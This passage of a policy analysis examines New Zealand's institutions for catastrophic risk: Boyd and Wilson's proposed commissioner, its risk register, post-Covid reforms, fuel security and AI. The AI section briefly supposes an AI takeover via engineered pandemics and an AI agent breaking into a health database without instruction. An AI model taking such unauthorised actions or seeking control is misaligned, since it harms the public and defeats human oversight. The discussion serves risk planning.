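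The other foreign models in the article have different weaknesses. Sweden's Council on the Future, which included the prime minister and seven members of parliament, worked on employment, a fossil-free society and global cooperation. The British government's foresight team takes on projects only if a department will champion them, which is little help with a risk that no department is responsible for. Singapore, which may come closest on anticipation, has a centre that uses artificial intelligence to help analysts across government spot threats, but the centre serves the government and doesn't provide a public check on it.

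None of these countries had the office that Boyd and Wilson proposed, so they have no example of it working.

### Whether an outsider can coordinate a government

Independence would help the commissioner assess risks and publish findings but make it harder to coordinate a response, a conflict that Boyd and Wilson do not resolve. Suppose the commissioner found that farms would run out of diesel within months of a war that stopped imports. The commissioner could publish the finding and compare the cost of a fuel reserve with that of other precautions. But energy officials would have to design the reserve, the Treasury would have to fund it, and ministers would have to decide who got the fuel first. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet can bring these people together because it works for the prime minister. A commissioner would have much less power to do so, and one who took charge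 of the reserve would later have to judge their own work.

A commissioner could compare risks and expose gaps, and distance from ministers would protect those findings. But that distance would also keep the commissioner away from decisions, making it hard to coordinate the response. Boyd and Wilson write that the responsible body must be close to both the prime minister and Parliament.

Boyd and Wilson partly answer the concern that ministers would ignore the advice. They call transparency a "commitment device" because a government that has published a risk must either deal with it or openly accept it. Covid-19 is a reason for caution, because experts warned publicly about coronaviruses for years and governments did neither. The article includes reporting duties for the commissioner but none for ministers. The proposal would be stronger if ministers had a legal duty to answer each recommendation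 by a deadline. They could still refuse to act, but there would be a record of who refused and why.

Independence from ministers does not by itself make an office apolitical. One of the functions in the article is to reach consensus on "acceptable risk" among stakeholders, including future generations, who cannot take part. Someone would have to decide what they would want, and that is a political judgement even if that person belongs to no party.

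### Public support

*Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* (Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,012 New Zealand adults, weighted to match the population by age, gender, education and ethnicity. The survey found that 66% supported the government developing specific plans for extreme risks, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and 60% supported a dedicated commission or agency to monitor and report on such risks. Opposition was between 8% and 15%, and about a quarter of people were neutral or unsure.

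Support differed little by political orientation, gender or ethnicity, and trust in scientists predicted it best. Allowing for the margin of error, support for the commission or agency was between 56% and 63%, so sampling error does not explain the majority. In their 2025 article, Boyd and Wilson cite that range as the level of support for institutional reforms.

The result suggests that a new office would face little public hostility. It is weaker evidence that people want this particular office, because "commission or agency" also describes the kind of commission that Boyd and Wilson thought was not central enough. Respondents can also support an agency in a survey without giving up anything else. Kerr and colleagues name competing priorities as one possible reason for doubt, and they recommend citizens' assemblies to find out how people weigh this work against other demands.

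Politicians seem less interested. Before the 2023 election, the Public Health Communication Centre surveyed the five parties in Parliament, and Wilson said their answers showed inadequate concern, according to Scoop's *Will NZ’s Next Government Face Up To Future Catastrophic Risks?*. Voters may like the idea but rarely choose a party because of it, which could explain the difference.

### The chief risk officer and the third line of defence

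Boyd and Wilson have become more flexible about what form the institution should take. In a University of Otago release about the survey, Wilson suggested that New Zealand could share an agency with Australia. That would pool scarce expertise, but such an agency could hardly be an office of the New Zealand Parliament. In their 2025 article, Boyd and Wilson offered a chief risk officer as an alternative to the commissioner and recommended the "three lines of defence" model that many companies use to manage risk.

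In a company, the managers who run each part of the business are the first line, because they deal with its risks every day. Specialist risk staff, the second line, set common rules and monitor the managers. Internal auditors, the third line, check everyone else's work and report to the board, so that the managers they criticise cannot silence them. In New Zealand's government, individual departments would be the first line and DPMC roughly the second.

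In April 2026 Boyd and Wilson proposed that either an independent parliamentary commissioner or a national chief risk officer could supply the third line, but these are different jobs. A company's chief risk officer usually belongs to the second line and works closely with the chief executive. A government version working beside the prime minister would be well placed to coordinate departments but badly placed to criticise the prime minister, while the reverse would be true of a commissioner.

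The third line suits the commissioner better than the broad role proposed in 2021, because DPMC would keep the job of coordination and the commissioner would check whether DPMC had done it. It also strengthens the case for Gluckman and Bardsley's original choice, since the third line is a form of audit and New Zealand already has an Auditor-General. Boyd and Wilson can still argue that extreme risks need an office of their own. But a select committee cannot order ministers to fix what an auditor finds, as a company's board can order its managers to do.

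## How New Zealand's risk register and reforms treat extreme risks, including AI

Since Boyd and Wilson's 2021 article, New Zealand's government has reorganised the officials who manage national risks and published its list of those risks, which now includes AI. The public version gives no likelihoods, describes AI mainly as something people might misuse, and omits nuclear war and volcanic winter. The government has not set up the independent office that Boyd and Wilson proposed.

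### From a secret register to a short public list

In 2018, officials had drafted a National Risk Report for publication. It covered 22 hazards and threats, from landslides to armed conflict, with chapters on how they chose scenarios and judged likelihood and consequences. Ministers considered the draft, but nobody took it to Cabinet for approval. DPMC (2022) released it only after a member of the public had requested official risk papers and complained to the Ombudsman, who reviews refusals of such requests. DPMC warned that agencies had never agreed on the contents and that the draft was out of date.

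In 2021 Boyd and Wilson could say only that New Zealand's risk register "apparently" held 42 risks. By May 2024 the list was public on a Cabinet Office website, with a short description of each risk and the agency responsible for it. The list had no entry for AI, and the agency responsible for space weather and the loss of satellite navigation was still "to be confirmed".

The list then shrank to 25 risks (14 hazards and 11 threats) in an annex to DPMC's November 2025 briefing on hazards. A year later, DPMC's website gave the total as 28, but the table there had the same 25 rows. The totals match if water, telecommunications, transport and energy infrastructure count as four risks instead of one, so the higher total does not mean that officials had added three new risks.

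Officials merged some of the original 42 risks, such as floods and severe weather. Others, including corruption and biodiversity loss, no longer have their own entries. Two of the missing entries matter for extreme risks, namely weapons proliferation (which included weapons of mass destruction) and a sudden shock to energy or commodity prices. The new entries cover emerging technologies and deliberate interference with space systems.

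The public still sees only a small part of the register. According to DPMC's one-page summary of the national risk framework, the full register is meant to identify causes, consequences, gaps in management and priorities for action, and to track the status of each risk. The public page has brief descriptions but no likelihoods, worked scenarios or assessments of how well prepared the country is. The hazards briefing gives some figures for a few hazards, but the public cannot use the two documents to compare, for example, a pandemic with a cyberattack.

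DPMC argues that the list should be short because no register can capture every major risk and the government has to focus its limited resources where they will do the most good. This is reasonable, since senior officials can supervise 25 risks more closely than 42. The short descriptions are a bigger problem. "Communicable disease outbreak" could mean anything from a local epidemic to a pandemic that kills 450,000 people, and without a scenario the public cannot tell how severe an outbreak officials are preparing for.

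The case for withholding detail rests on the Official Information Act, which protects national security, international relations, confidential advice to ministers and the frank expression of opinions. DPMC cited all of these grounds when it withheld an entire annex to a 2025 Cabinet paper. The security argument is strong for terrorism, because describing the country's weak points could help an attacker, but weak for volcanoes. DPMC has also already published estimated deaths from pandemics and tsunamis.

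One compromise would be to publish the details of hazards and redact those of threats. But DPMC classes armed conflict and AI as threats, so two of the main sources of extreme risk would remain among the least visible.

### The reforms after Covid-19

As prime minister, Christopher Luxon took two papers on national risk to Cabinet. In the first, part of DPMC's *National Risk and Resilience* release, he wrote that New Zealand had no formal strategy for managing national risks in advance. He cited an estimate that the country had spent an average of more than 4% of its national income a year over two decades on responding to and recovering from natural hazards. The paper led to the National Risk and Resilience Framework, which Cabinet confirmed in December 2024. Cabinet put DPMC in charge of the framework and asked the prime minister to report back every year on how well it was working.

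Luxon was blunter in the second paper, from September 2025, also in DPMC's *National Risk and Resilience* series. He told Cabinet that unclear roles and weak oversight were undermining the government's work. Agencies held four overlapping kinds of responsibility, and significant risks could go unmanaged because no agency was in overall charge of them. "We are too slow," he wrote. Boyd and Wilson had made a similar complaint about accountability four years earlier.

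Cabinet replaced the four roles with two. For each national risk, a strategic coordination agency now leads the long-term work across government, while a lead agency prepares for the emergency and manages the response. Cabinet also created the National Resilience Board, chaired by the head of DPMC, to oversee all the national risks together.

The same paper reported early modelling of several plausible catastrophes that could cost between NZ$100 billion and NZ$400 billion, before counting deaths and injuries. Even the top figure is a fifth of NZ$2 trillion, so none of these events would qualify on cost alone as an extreme risk in Boyd and Wilson's sense. Luxon used "catastrophic" to mean catastrophic for New Zealand, which is sensible for a national government but leaves open whether officials modelled any global catastrophe.

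In separate work on pandemics, officials were using the first findings of the Royal Commission on Covid-19 to plan for future outbreaks, improve disease surveillance and review the relevant laws, according to the hazards briefing.

Parliament has also reconsidered long-term insights briefings. A government bill would have replaced 34 briefings with one from DPMC, RNZ (2026) reported in March. The Clerk of the House, a senior parliamentary official, had told members of concerns about the changes to the briefings (RNZ, 2025). Of the 94 submitters on the bill, 68 opposed it, often for other reasons. Some submitters asked how the bill would keep the public service focused on the long term, according to the committee's report (New Zealand Parliament, 2025). The *Public Service Amendment Act 2026* came into force in June.

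If the final law kept the single briefing, someone will at last have to prioritise long-term risks across departments. But the country will also lose 33 chances for a department to raise a danger that DPMC has overlooked.

The table below compares the new system with the seven features Boyd and Wilson wanted. The ratings are a judgement based on the published documents, and neither DPMC nor Boyd and Wilson made them.

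| Feature | Evidence from the new system | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Planning for catastrophic risks is a stated priority, but several extreme risks have no entry | Partly met |
| Central | One board oversees all national risks | Mostly met |
| Coordinating | Each risk has a coordinating agency, though the arrangement is new | Mostly met on paper |
| Apolitical | DPMC runs the system and the prime minister reports on it | Not met |
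| Transparent | The list is public, but the assessments are not | Partly met |
| Adaptive | Officials have revised the list and added AI, but no outside body has a standing duty to test their plans | Partly met |
| Accountable | Agencies answer to DPMC and Cabinet, with no equivalent duty to report to Parliament | Partly met |

The reforms have done the most for work that benefits from authority over other departments, and the least for work that benefits from independence from ministers. DPMC assigns the roles, chairs the main board and assures ministers that the system works. It is also the coordinating agency for terrorism, foreign interference and emerging technologies. Coordinating agencies must report to DPMC on how well they are managing their risks, so DPMC reports to itself on AI. An independent commissioner or auditor would be especially useful there.

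### AI as the test case

Boyd and Wilson wanted the government to plan for AI catastrophes before they proposed a commissioner. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, described six risks:

- the erosion of democracy, as false material makes it hard for voters to know what is true;
- totalitarianism, as surveillance becomes cheap and constant;
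- violent conflict, including failures of autonomous weapons;
- AI making other dangers worse, for example by helping someone create a pathogen;
- artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability, if its goals conflict with human wellbeing or one state uses it to dominate the others;
- risks that nobody has yet identified.

Several of these could happen without anyone intending harm. On autonomous weapons, Boyd and Wilson worried more about machines running out of control than about machines following a bad order. They compared this with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms wiped 9% off a major American share index in half an hour.

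Boyd and Wilson recommended work on international agreements, more research into the risks, regulation of some technologies and better long-term planning. They also wanted a specialist unit, and suggested spending about NZ$25 million in the first year on analysing AI and other catastrophic risks. At first they wanted the unit inside the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) or another ministry, with some independence, but by late 2021 they had decided the job needed an office outside the government.

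In 2020, Boyd and Wilson did not think artificial general intelligence was a pressing concern, but they asked policymakers to agree in advance which signals would make them act sooner. This was good advice because it did not depend on anyone correctly predicting when the technology would arrive. Neither the public register nor the hazards briefing contains such a list.

The government has dealt with one of Boyd and Wilson's complaints. In 2020 it was unclear who had to anticipate extreme risks, and now the risk register names the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC).

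Officials released the draft hazards briefing in August 2025. In *New government document on hazards*, Wilson, Kerr and Boyd identified four omissions from the draft, listing AI catastrophe first. Their examples included cyberattacks, interference with the systems that control nuclear weapons, and an eventual AI takeover by means such as several simultaneous engineered pandemics. They wrote that the draft recognised some of AI's benefits but failed to address these dangers adequately.

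The final version still presents AI mainly as a tool, for example for detecting small earthquakes or assessing damage from satellite images. DPMC does warn about AI-amplified disinformation and the world's dependence on a few chip companies. The department says it left out disruption from AI because the briefing covers hazards, which it defines as non-malicious, and it treats such disruption as a national security threat, which it defines as malicious.

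This division leaves AI accidents without a clear place. The register's entry is called "Technological disruption due to adoption or misuse of emerging, critical and sensitive technologies", and "adoption" could include unintended harm. But every example in the entry involves a hostile or deceptive purpose. The two that mention AI are automated cyberattacks and disinformation, and the others are malicious biotechnology, breaking encryption with quantum computers, and intercepting or manipulating data on communication networks.

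Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into a New Zealand health database without being told to. The register's entry on major cyber incidents would probably apply, because it defines an incident by the effect on data. The entry lists the sources of such incidents as states, criminal groups and individuals, but officials would still know who should respond. It is much less clear that anyone would have planned for an intrusion no human had directed, or for a foreign developer that was slow to disclose what its agent had done.

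A breach like this would be far too small to be an extreme risk, but it shows how officials who look only for attackers could miss harm from AI. The unpublished register may already cover such accidents. If it doesn't, DPMC could, with little work, add an accident to its examples and write a scenario for it.

Elsewhere in government, the National Cyber Security Centre is paying attention to malicious use of AI. In its *Cyber Threat Report 2026*, released in September, it urged business leaders to prepare for threats that AI is transforming.

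### Nuclear war and volcanic winter

Nuclear war is harder to find in the register than AI. The armed conflict entry focuses on wars to which New Zealand chooses to commit forces or other national capabilities, but a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere would harm the country even if it stayed out. The trade disruption entry now lists armed conflict as a possible cause, so the register covers the loss of imports, but neither entry mentions blocked sunlight or failed harvests.

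The volcanic entry describes ash, lava, mudflows and gas, which mostly endanger people near the eruption. DPMC added a passage between the draft and final versions of the hazards briefing on how an eruption on the scale of Tambora could cool the planet and cause widespread crop failures. It estimated that such eruptions happen once or twice every thousand years.

An official briefing therefore includes volcanic winter but not nuclear winter, although farmers would face many of the same problems in both. Dividing risks into hazards and threats makes sense for deciding who investigates a cause, but it is a poor way to plan for consequences that several causes share.

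### The Hormuz crisis and two proposed registers

In their 2025 article on the draft briefing, Boyd and Wilson argued for planning around these shared consequences. They welcomed the draft's emphasis on prevention but thought it treated hazards too separately. They borrowed a model in which long-running stresses make the world fragile and a sudden trigger causes a crisis. Heavy reliance on a few food exporters is a stress, for example, and a volcanic eruption that covers Asian ports in ash is a trigger.

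They listed 14 such stresses, including the spread of AI, and concluded that New Zealand's greatest weakness is the loss of trade, because nearly every global catastrophe would disrupt it. They recommended minimum fuel reserves for farming and transport, local biofuel production and a way to make payments offline. These proposals are more convincing than the theory behind them. The list of stresses ranges so widely, from economic inequality to toxic chemicals, that it gives officials little idea where to start, and a fuel reserve can be justified without it.

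In April 2026 Boyd and Wilson credited officials with a "substantially better" final briefing. They praised the Tambora passage, the inclusion of the register, the stronger focus on basic needs and the suggestion that citizens' assemblies could help with difficult choices. But they described the register as little more than "a list of bad things" and noted that liquid fuel appeared only in a single phrase in the annex.

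By then, conflict in the Middle East had led to a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil shipping route, and fuel had become an urgent problem. In 2023 Boyd and Wilson's research project on national resilience had ranked an updated fuel plan as the country's second most urgent need, behind a risk assessment that included global catastrophes. Boyd told Scoop in May 2026 that the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade had also modelled "this exact scenario" in July 2025, and he blamed institutions rather than a lack of foresight.

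If Boyd is right about the modelling, the crisis is good evidence that governments can foresee a problem and still fail to prepare. It is weaker evidence that New Zealand needs another body to identify risks, because researchers and officials had already identified this one. It would be more useful to ask what would have made ministers act.

Boyd and Wilson propose publishing the vulnerability register alongside a costed mitigation register, which would list ways to protect each essential system. For fuel, for instance, this second register could give the price of a larger reserve, biofuel plants and electric farm machinery, and show which disasters each would help with. A reserve would help after a nuclear war or the closure of a shipping route. Biofuel made from canola could provide fuel for longer, but a volcanic winter might damage the crop.

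Ministers could still reject every option, but voters would know what protection ministers had turned down and how much it would have cost. The approach suits fuel and food better than AI, because stored diesel could keep farms running after an AI-caused failure but would not prevent one. In their 2025 article, Boyd and Wilson suggest separate measures for prevention, including human oversight of critical systems, "kill switches" and designs that stop one failure from spreading to every system at once.
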